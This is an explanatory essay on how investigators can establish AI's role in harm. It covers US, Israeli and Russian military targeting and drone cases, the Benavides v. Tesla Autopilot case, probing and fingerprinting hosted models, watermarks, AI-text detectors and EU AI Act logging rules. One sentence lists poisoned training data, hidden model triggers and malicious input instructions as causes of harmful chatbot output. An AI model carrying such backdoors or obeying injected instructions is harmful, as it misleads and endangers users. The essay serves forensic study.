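Weapons that carry their own targeting software are an exception. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes two American examples, an attack drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash. Recognising one in a photograph would establish that the software was deployed and suggest that it was used, though an operator might have steered the weapon by hand.

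Contracts, tenders and budgets can show that an army bought a system. Even these records are limited for Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the programme's budget is classified and that it has been exempt for years from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. A complete set of contracts would still not show that the system was deployed, because some of the software armies buy never reaches the field. Investigators need other evidence of deployment, such as a job advert for operators at a particular base.

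Officials' statements are often the best evidence of deployment. During the war with Iran in 2026, Central Command's commander and spokesperson said that their forces were using a variety of AI tools, without naming any. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that her separate reporting showed the Maven Smart System was among them. Together, the official statements and her reporting make a solid case for deployment. But officials rarely discuss individual strikes, and they have reasons to exaggerate what a new system can do when things are going well and to play it down after a disaster.

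### Counting the dead

Casualty recorders compile a file on each reported attack. The Intercept (2020) described how Airwars built its database on Somalia from US Africa Command's statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media posts. Airwars concluded that civilian deaths might be up to 6,800% higher than the command admitted.

For some attacks, investigators can give only a range for the number of civilians killed. On 6 December 2017, the month Maven reached Somalia, a vehicle carrying fighters from the Islamist group al-Shabaab exploded. Amnesty International reported that five civilians had died in what it thought was a US airstrike, but Africa Command denied striking the area that day. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline therefore lists 0–5 civilian deaths.

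Investigators also have to decide which country carried out a strike. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) used Airwars' data to count 329 likely US airstrikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. Outsiders attributed the other 84, about a quarter, to the United States on their own judgement. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate there, so investigators can attribute another state's strike to the United States. But if they left out every unclaimed strike, a military could shrink the record by not claiming its strikes.

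Open-source investigation does sometimes lead to official admissions. Airwars documented the campaign in Yemen strike by strike, and in August 2026 a US Department of Defense report accepted that two of the strikes had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). But DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

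A single casualty file establishes the harm but doesn't support any claims about AI's role. Hundreds of files together might support such claims, because researchers can look for changes in the pattern of harm when an army introduces an AI system.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The best-known rules for handling open-source evidence are in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

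Investigators have to collect material quickly, since people delete posts. They save each item with its web address, the page's underlying code and a note of who captured it and when. They also compute a hash, a short string derived from the file, which will be different if it is recomputed after anyone alters the file. These records begin the chain of custody.

Verification then has three parts:

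- **The source.** Investigators ask who first posted the item, whether that person could have known what they describe, and what interest they had in it.
- **The file.** They examine its metadata, such as the recorded time and device, and look for signs of editing.
- **The content.** They check the place and time against independent material, and whether the item is complete and consistent with itself and with other evidence.

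These methods work less well for a claim about software than for a video of an explosion. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have been alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven played no part in that strike. An investigator following the protocol could confirm that the account was real and that its owner had worked on Maven. But the claim is about what would have happened with different software, and an investigator can't check that against a photograph or a map.

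### The Somalia study

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried the statistical approach. The US military had installed Maven's algorithms in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where its special forces were stationed. Shabibi (2026) took that date from Manson's reporting and compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of it in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The ratios and deaths per strike below follow from the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

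| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore due to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

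The second part is less certain than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If strikes in both periods had been equally likely to harm civilians, a gap at least this wide between the two rates would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem is that the US changed its rules for strikes in the same period. Strikes in Somalia had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities" and loosened those rules. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

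The surge in bombing also began before the software arrived. Amnesty International found that the US had tripled its airstrikes in Somalia since April 2017, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Amnesty International; The Hidden US War in Somalia*. An archived count in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* lists at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number.

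Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He does conclude that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is true, but it doesn't show that Maven failed to help, because the same change in rules that could create a false impression of harm could also hide a real benefit.

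#### Two causes and one number

A before-and-after comparison produces one number, here 54 additional deaths. Suppose, for simplicity, that this number is the effect of the new rules plus the effect of Maven. The rules might have added all 54 deaths and Maven none, the rules might have added 20 and Maven 34, or the rules might have added 70 and Maven prevented 16. All three fit the data equally well, and more years of data from before and after wouldn't help to choose between them.

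It isn't even clear that Maven was used enough to have an effect. The algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so the labels flickered on and off, and they picked up everything. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them, Manson told Hendrix. The operators disconnected the software, which "may as well have been in a closet", according to a line Kraus quotes from Manson's book. They started using it again after the project sent a contractor to work beside them. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

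December 2017 is therefore when the software was deployed, not when it was used. It was switched off or ignored during some of the 153 later strikes, and nobody outside the military knows how many.

#### What comparison would work?

The looser rules came several months before Maven, so strikes between April and November 2017 happened under the new rules without the software. Airwars already has dated files on the strikes and could now compare those months with 2018, which would at least hold the rules roughly constant. The numbers would be small, and the period when analysts had disconnected Maven would make any effect of the software harder to detect.

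A better design, called difference-in-differences, needs a second place where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14% to 21% at a base with Maven, and from 12% to 17% at a base with the same new rules but no Maven. If the rules had the same effect at both bases, they explain five of the seven percentage points at the first base and leave two for Maven.

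That condition may not hold. Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and Maven's integration lead told her the place was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. If the military sent Maven first to places where it tolerated more risk, harm might have risen faster in those places even without Maven. Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, so researchers with the installation dates could compare many early sites with many late ones and check whether harm had followed similar trends at both before Maven arrived, but most of those dates are secret.

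The most convincing comparison would be between individual strikes made from the same base in the same months, some with Maven and some without. But analysts might save the software for the hardest cases, which would make it look worse than it is. Comparing strikes made during unplanned outages with strikes made while the software was running would avoid this problem, because such outages don't depend on how difficult the targets are. Only someone with the military's logs could do this analysis.

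Whatever the study design, researchers should count total deaths as well as deaths per strike. Maven is meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it led to 50 more strikes, each carried out as carefully as earlier ones, it contributed to every civilian death in those 50, but a study of deaths per strike alone would find no effect.

### Barisha

During the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, so no statistics are needed to see how it might have mattered. Journalists had reconstructed the strike there in detail years before they had any reason to ask whether software played a role.

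A photographer took pictures of the wrecked van the next day. The American broadcaster NPR interviewed Barakat, the survivor, and relatives of the two dead men, then sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act for its file. The military maintained that the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) tested that claim against the military's own report.

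According to the report, troops watched the van approach an intersection at 11:26 p.m. and then drive 165 metres towards them. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road before the aircraft's fire hit the van.

The rest of the military's case was also weak. A pilot had reported a secondary explosion, which suggested weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. An official conceded in an email that nobody had fired from the van. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out the intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. The military never contacted Barakat, but the Zomia Center, a group that helps victims of military strikes,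 had receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike.

By 2023, there was strong public evidence that the military had hit three farm workers by mistake. NPR's account contains nothing about AI. The software's role became public in Manson's 2026 book, and only because she had persuaded people who built and used Maven to talk.

These accounts still amount to one source, the book. Shabibi relies on it for Maven's role in the strike, and *Point, click, destroy*, which also mentions Maven's use in the raid, is a review of it.

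Investigators also need to match the book's account to the Pentagon's file. Shabibi writes that Maven detected "a vehicle" as Barakat's headed through the village, and assumes that the vehicle was Barakat's, which is likely but not certain. If Maven flagged the van before 11:26, it may well be the reason the troops were watching the intersection. If it flagged the van later, the troops had already seen it, and little remains of the case that the software contributed. A timestamp for Maven's detection could settle this, but it would have to come from the military.

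### Lavender and the Gospel

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza included several insiders' descriptions of how they used the software, which the Somalia study lacked. Yuval Abraham's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. His *'Lavender'* (2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They told him that Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

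According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to check that the person was male. The army had approved this reliance on the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90% of the time.

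These claims cover more than anything outsiders have on Maven in Somalia. They describe deployment and use, and they also bear on contribution, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name can't be adding much independent judgement. They include an error rate too, though a false label can result from bad data rather than from the software misreading it.

The Guardian received the same six officers' accounts before they were published and reported them too, so its story adds a second newsroom's judgement but no new witnesses. Better support comes from the military itself. Its website had described the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had explained in a lecture at Tel Aviv University how his team used machine learning to find members of Hamas.

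The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal requirements. The denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture. The description of the analysts' duties might accurately reflect the rules, in which case the dispute is over whether officers followed them. Outsiders' evidence on that question comes from six anonymous sources found by one journalist, and officers who were troubled by what they did are probably more willing to talk than those who weren't. The sources' agreement on the details is good evidence that some units worked this way, but weaker evidence of how many did.

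### From the system to a single strike

If an airstrike in Gaza in October 2023 killed a man and his family at home, the officers' accounts would make it plausible that Lavender had marked him. But the Gospel might have recommended the building, an analyst might have put the man on a list years earlier, or soldiers under fire might have called in the strike.

An investigator who says that AI was used in an attack has to specify which program was used and at which stage. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage, with software involved at each. One program detects unusual activity at a building, another translates an intercepted text message, another matches the phone to a man, and others score him as a threat and classify the people loading trucks outside. Evidence that an army uses automatic translation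 is not evidence that it used software to score this man as a threat.

General evidence alone can sometimes make it very likely that an AI system supported a particular strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If "almost all" means 95%, and investigators know nothing else about one of these strikes, there is a 95% chance that Maven supported it.

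Many people would still hesitate to call that proof, and an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen shows why. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, which on paper meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win a case against that spectator, since none of the evidence is about them in particular. The Iran figure has the same weakness, because it would be the same even if this strike were one of the few that officers planned without Maven. An analyst's memory of the night would probably be different in that case.

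How much this matters depends on how the finding will be used. A legislator deciding whether to demand records about Maven can rely on the 95% figure, but a court deciding whether the software's maker owes money to one family should want evidence about that family's case. "Supported" could also mean either that Maven chose the target or that it displayed a map while a person chose the target.

Error rates are even harder to apply to a single case. If the officers' 10% is correct and Lavender did mark the man in the example, the odds that he was wrongly marked are 1 to 9 without other evidence. Investigators might then find that he had worked at a clinic for years and that no armed group had published a death notice claiming him. If such evidence is ten times as likely for a civilian as for a fighter, the odds become 10 to 9, which raises the probability that he was wrongly marked from 10%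 to about 53%.

All of that assumes that Lavender marked him, which investigators usually can't show. Even if they could, they would still have to find out whether he was already on an analyst's list, and they can't learn that about one man from the 37,000 names or the 20 seconds.

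## What can be learned from wreckage, onboard computers and outputs?

Maven and Lavender run on computers far from where the bombs land, so a crater holds no trace of them. Some weapons and many new cars carry their AI on board, and an investigator who reaches the wreck may find the computer that ran it. When the software ran on a company's servers, outsiders have only its outputs, such as a letter, a chat or a decision, and have to infer from those what the software did.

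### Drones recovered in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone specialists told The New York Times that the drone's own software had chosen what to hit. According to The Insider's summary of that reporting, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards the station, and the software then took over and searched for propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

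Most of the evidence comes from wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that drones from these attacks carried cameras but no antennas, and that the six or so flying together on 6 July sent no radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers costing a few hundred dollars that robot builders use to process video. The storage was unencrypted, so the investigators could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, which a drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code that they said listed the types of target the drone would recognise and attack.

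Investigators can check rival explanations against these finds, as the chemical weapons investigators did at Kafr Zeita. Steering by radio would require an antenna, so the absence of one rules that out. An operator could also steer through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, which needs no antenna and gives off no signal, so investigators should check for a spool. The drone might also have flown without AI to coordinates entered before launch, but then it would not have needed a video computer or a list of target types. It's harder to rule out that the software used its camera only to navigate, and that target recognition was installed but switched off.

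Footage of a drone's last few seconds can help show whether a person or software was steering it. The maker of the Lancet, a Russian drone, has credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the final manoeuvres looked like a person's steering.

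The public evidence about the Zaporizhzhia drone that killed people is weaker than the evidence about the others. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia Jetson computer in each. The article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, although Ukrainian investigators said they had examined it. This problem is likely to recur, because a warhead that explodes tends to destroy the computer, so the best-preserved computers come from drones that failed to explode. Nvidia, a useful independent source because it is not a party to the war, confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, but it could confirm only the hardware.

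### Chips, modems and stored code

A Jetson, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI software, is by itself weak evidence that software chose a target. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported that it contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin. But it also had a radio modem and equipment for sending video or receiving commands, according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, so a person could have been watching through the camera and choosing the target. Ukrainian intelligence has since found a Jetson in a Russian cruise missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Its presence shows that the missile could run AI software,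 but not what software it ran.

A missing part can be better evidence. Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, tracked the design of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that also carries a Jetson. Those Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. She concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Her evidence comes largely from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence, and TechRadar notes that no independent source has confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U as AI-enabled.

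The dates also weaken one of Bondar's examples. In May 2025 a group of seven V2Us reportedly left its planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

Taking a drone apart can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI features for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Orions found none of the advanced computing that onboard AI usually needs. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance. But some of the AI that Kronshtadt described was for the operator's workstation on the ground, so examining the wreckage would not reveal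 it.

The type of drone does not identify its software either. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft. In April 2026 Bondar described Molniyas as having a simple homing system that follows a high-contrast moving object after an operator locks onto it. Three months later, investigators in Zaporizhzhia described Molniyas that picked their own targets. A photograph of a broken wing would not show which system a particular Molniya carried.

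Investigators could learn more from stored code. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that detects objects in images. For each video frame, the network draws boxes around the objects it detects and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rest of the program determines which boxes to act on. An investigator who recovered this software could read the list of labels, find the score needed to trigger an attack, and run the network on video of the place where people died. Suppose the network labels a school minibus a military truck with a score of 0.8, and the drone attacks anything scored above 0.6. That would be good evidence of error, but the score would vary with light, angle and distance, so the investigator should test many simulated approaches.

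In Zaporizhzhia, there is strong evidence that the software was deployed, and it was likely used, but whether it contributed to the harm is uncertain. Operators had already sent the drone to a petrol station, and a human pilot aiming at the same tanks might have killed the same people or more. The software may also have identified the tanks correctly while the aircraft turned too slowly to avoid the building.

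### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Public discussion of an earlier case went further than the evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on the previous year's fighting around Tripoli. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets soon reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

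The passage doesn't establish that. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the retreating forces, and "remotely engaged" could describe a person flying a drone from a distance. The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control. The head of STM, its manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a photograph of the wreckage can't prove him wrong.

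Identifying the weapon was enough for the panel's main purpose. An embargo forbids delivering a weapon whatever mode it flies in, so finding a Kargu-2 in Libya was good evidence of a violation. To establish the mode, investigators would have needed the settings stored in the drone or a recording of radio signals during the attack.

### The computer in the Tesla

A car's computer is more likely to survive, and the victims' lawyers can sometimes obtain it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was on. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside it.

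In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides's family and Angulo wanted the collision snapshot, data showing what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data. Their lawyers then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly who, according to The Spokesman-Review, had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data.

He protected the original by working from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage. Switching on the original near an internet connection was risky because, as PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains, Autopilot computers at the time uploaded crash data to Tesla and then marked their own copy for deletion. Marking data for deletion usually just lets a computer reuse the space, so the data can remain until something overwrites it.

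The lawyers met him in a Starbucks near Miami airport, where he plugged the copy into his laptop. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to The Washington Post (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A Tesla lawyer later told the Post that the company had handled the matter clumsily and had not thought it had the data. Whatever the reason, Tesla's statement was wrong, and the plaintiffs could show this only because they had a second copy.

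The hacker, who was anonymous and worked in a café, would have made a poor witness and did not testify. His absence mattered less because another expert could repeat the search on the same copy. At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers showed an enhanced video of the crash that included data from the Autopilot computer. Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording, but Only Disclosed It* quotes a CBS News report that the lawyers considered it their most important evidence.

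In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation Tesla owed at $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The recovered data was direct evidence of what the software had detected, but it did not settle whether the software contributed to the crash. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. In a similar case in Texas, a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. US crash investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The Florida plaintiffs also argued that the software should have warned McGee, and that Tesla should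 not have let it run on a road it wasn't designed for.

To judge whether a warning could have prevented the crash, an investigator needs to know when the software first detected the SUV, as well as whether it did. The car was moving at about 28 metres per second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 42 metres before braking starts. If it then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 55 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). By this rough calculation, a warning would have had to come about 97 metres, or 3.5 seconds, before the impact to prevent it, though a later one might have made the crash less severe.

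Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's conclusion that Autopilot contributed to the crash, as Bolado (2026), in *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, reported. Tesla appealed, and in July several outside groups filed briefs supporting it:

- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible.
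- Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share.
- The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to a ruling that would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

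Even if Tesla wins on the size of the award or on the law of product design, the data will still be good evidence of what the car detected.

### Testing a system from outside

Early researchers imagined cases in which investigators could seize the AI system. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) asked whether the system caused the incident and why. In their hypothetical case study, an attacker had altered a drone's image recognition so that the drone would drop an object on a person. They invented the case because they knew of no publicly disclosed AI system designed to be malicious.

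Their approach to the first question is still useful. They ask how likely the suspected system is to have made the observed decisions, compared with other systems. The comparison can include people. Suppose an insurer's software misreads a particular type of medical bill in nine out of ten tests, while experienced staff misread it once in 30. Finding that mistake in a patient's file multiplies by 27 the odds that the software, rather than a staff member, read the bill.

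Many AI systems now run on a provider's servers, so an outsider has no hardware to seize but can still use behavioural probing, which means sending the system test inputs and studying its answers. An investigator looking into a chatbot's dangerous medical advice would first save the whole conversation, with the time and any version name the service displayed. The investigator would then send the same questions many times, because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and repeat the test with one detail changed at a time. If the advice appears only when the chatbot looks up a particular website, that website may be the source.

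Failing to reproduce the advice is weak evidence that the chatbot didn't give it. If the chatbot gives it once in every 10,000 answers, 100 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, yet a service that answers a million such questions a day would give it about 100 times a day. As a rule of thumb, if *n* tests never produce the advice, the investigator can be about 95% confident that the chatbot gives it in less than 3/*n* of its answers, which is 3% for 100 tests.

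Even if investigators can reproduce the advice, it could have any of several causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list includes poisoned training data, a hidden trigger in the model, malicious instructions in the input and a corrupted source document. It also includes harm caused by a system that nobody attacked and that worked as intended.

The provider may also have changed the model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Critics replied that the model had not lost mathematical ability and that the change was mostly in whether it tended to answer yes or no. Such a change is just as much of a problem for an investigator. Some providers keep dated versions available for a while, but without attestation an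 outsider has to trust that the version is labelled accurately.

### Identifying the model

Model fingerprinting is a way to identify which model a service runs on. In *LLMmap* (2024), Dario Pasquini and colleagues sent services carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with profiles of known models. They could tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. An investigator could use this to show that an insurer's chatbot runs on a model with a known fault. But the method identifies the model running during the test, which may not be the one that was running when the harm occurred. It also works only on services that outsiders can question, which rules out Maven.

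Even a correctly named model may behave differently from the public version. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the versions Meta had released. Eleven gave measurably different outputs. A company may, for example, compress a model to save money but keep its name, so tests of the public version may not apply to the compressed one.

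### Watermarks and AI-text detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to its system's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to pick green tokens. If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in a human writer's text will be green by chance.

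A person would therefore use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 130 green words is more than four standard deviations above that. Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts of that length would have 130 or more, so a count that high is very strong evidence that the system wrote the text.

Tracing text to a model by its watermark works only if the provider added one and someone with the key is willing to check for it. Heavy rewording can remove the watermark. Because the watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words, it also requires text that could be worded in many ways, such as a long chat. A map coordinate, a name on a target list or the words "claim denied" leave the model almost no choice, so watermarks are least useful for the short outputs that can do the most direct harm.

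AI-text detectors work without the provider's help, by looking for statistical patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. Their error rates vary widely. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, after it had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers and found that they wrongly flagged 61% on average. In the *RAID* benchmark (2024), by Liam Dugan and colleagues, the best detector caught 85% of AI texts when set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors of either kind on longer passages.

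The best detectors have improved, but these rates apply to the models and kinds of text the researchers tested. An investigator looking at an insurer's letters from 2026 should first run the detector on letters that staff certainly wrote, such as those from before the company bought any AI.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. An insurer has sent 1,000 refusal letters, and AI wrote 10% of them. The detector flags 90 of the 100 AI letters and 45 of the 900 human letters. Of the 135 flagged letters, 90 are AI-written, so a flagged letter has a 67% chance of being one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

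P(AI | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption about how many letters AI wrote.

| Share of letters AI wrote | Chance that a flagged letter is AI-written | Chance that an unflagged letter is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 89% | 4% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% |

So the same flag could be weak evidence against a company that rarely uses AI and near-proof against one that uses it for half its letters. A flag from a second, equally accurate detector would raise the 67% to 97% if the two made independent mistakes, but detectors often look for similar writing habits, so they may make the same mistakes.

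Investigators usually don't know the starting share, but they can estimate it from the whole collection of letters. If the detector flags a fraction *f* of them, the share that AI wrote is about (*f* − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05). For the 1,000 letters, *f* is 0.135 and the formula gives 10%. The estimate is sensitive to the detector's error rates. If the detector really flags 10% of human letters rather than 5%, and still flags 135 letters in total, the share that AI wrote is only about 4%. Still, if the detector flagged 5% of a company's letters in January and 30% in June, that would be good evidence that the company had begun using AI to write them, even if nobody could say for certain which ones.

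A patient whose insurer refused to pay for treatment could be certain that AI wrote the letter and still not know whether AI contributed to the decision. A member of staff may have made the decision and then asked a chatbot to word it politely. In another case, software may have recommended the refusal and a person typed the letter. The detector would flag the first letter and probably miss the second, although AI contributed to the refusal only in the second case.

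## What do the laws on logging require, and who may read the logs?

If the insurer's software had logged what it received, what it recommended and when a member of staff opened the recommendation, an investigator could see whether the software influenced the decision to refuse the patient's treatment or only worded the letter. Few laws require such a record. The broadest is the EU's AI Act of 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's logging duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

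### Which systems the AI Act covers

The logging rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. AI can also be high-risk because it is built into a product that other EU safety laws regulate, such as a medical device or a lift. Annex I lists those laws.

The lists have gaps. For private health insurance, Annex III covers software that assesses risk and sets prices but does not mention software that decides claims, so the insurer in the example might not have to keep a log. Article 6 also lets a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) treat a listed system as low-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption does not cover software that profiles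 people. A provider that uses the exemption is in effect deciding in advance that its system won't contribute to a harm, and an investigator would later need the logs to check that.

The Act also excludes AI that organisations use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, extends this exclusion to civilian systems that an army uses for such purposes, with or without modifying them. If a hospital and an army ran the same image-recognition software, only the hospital would have to keep logs. The Act would not cover Maven or Lavender even if an EU country used them.

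### What a log must contain

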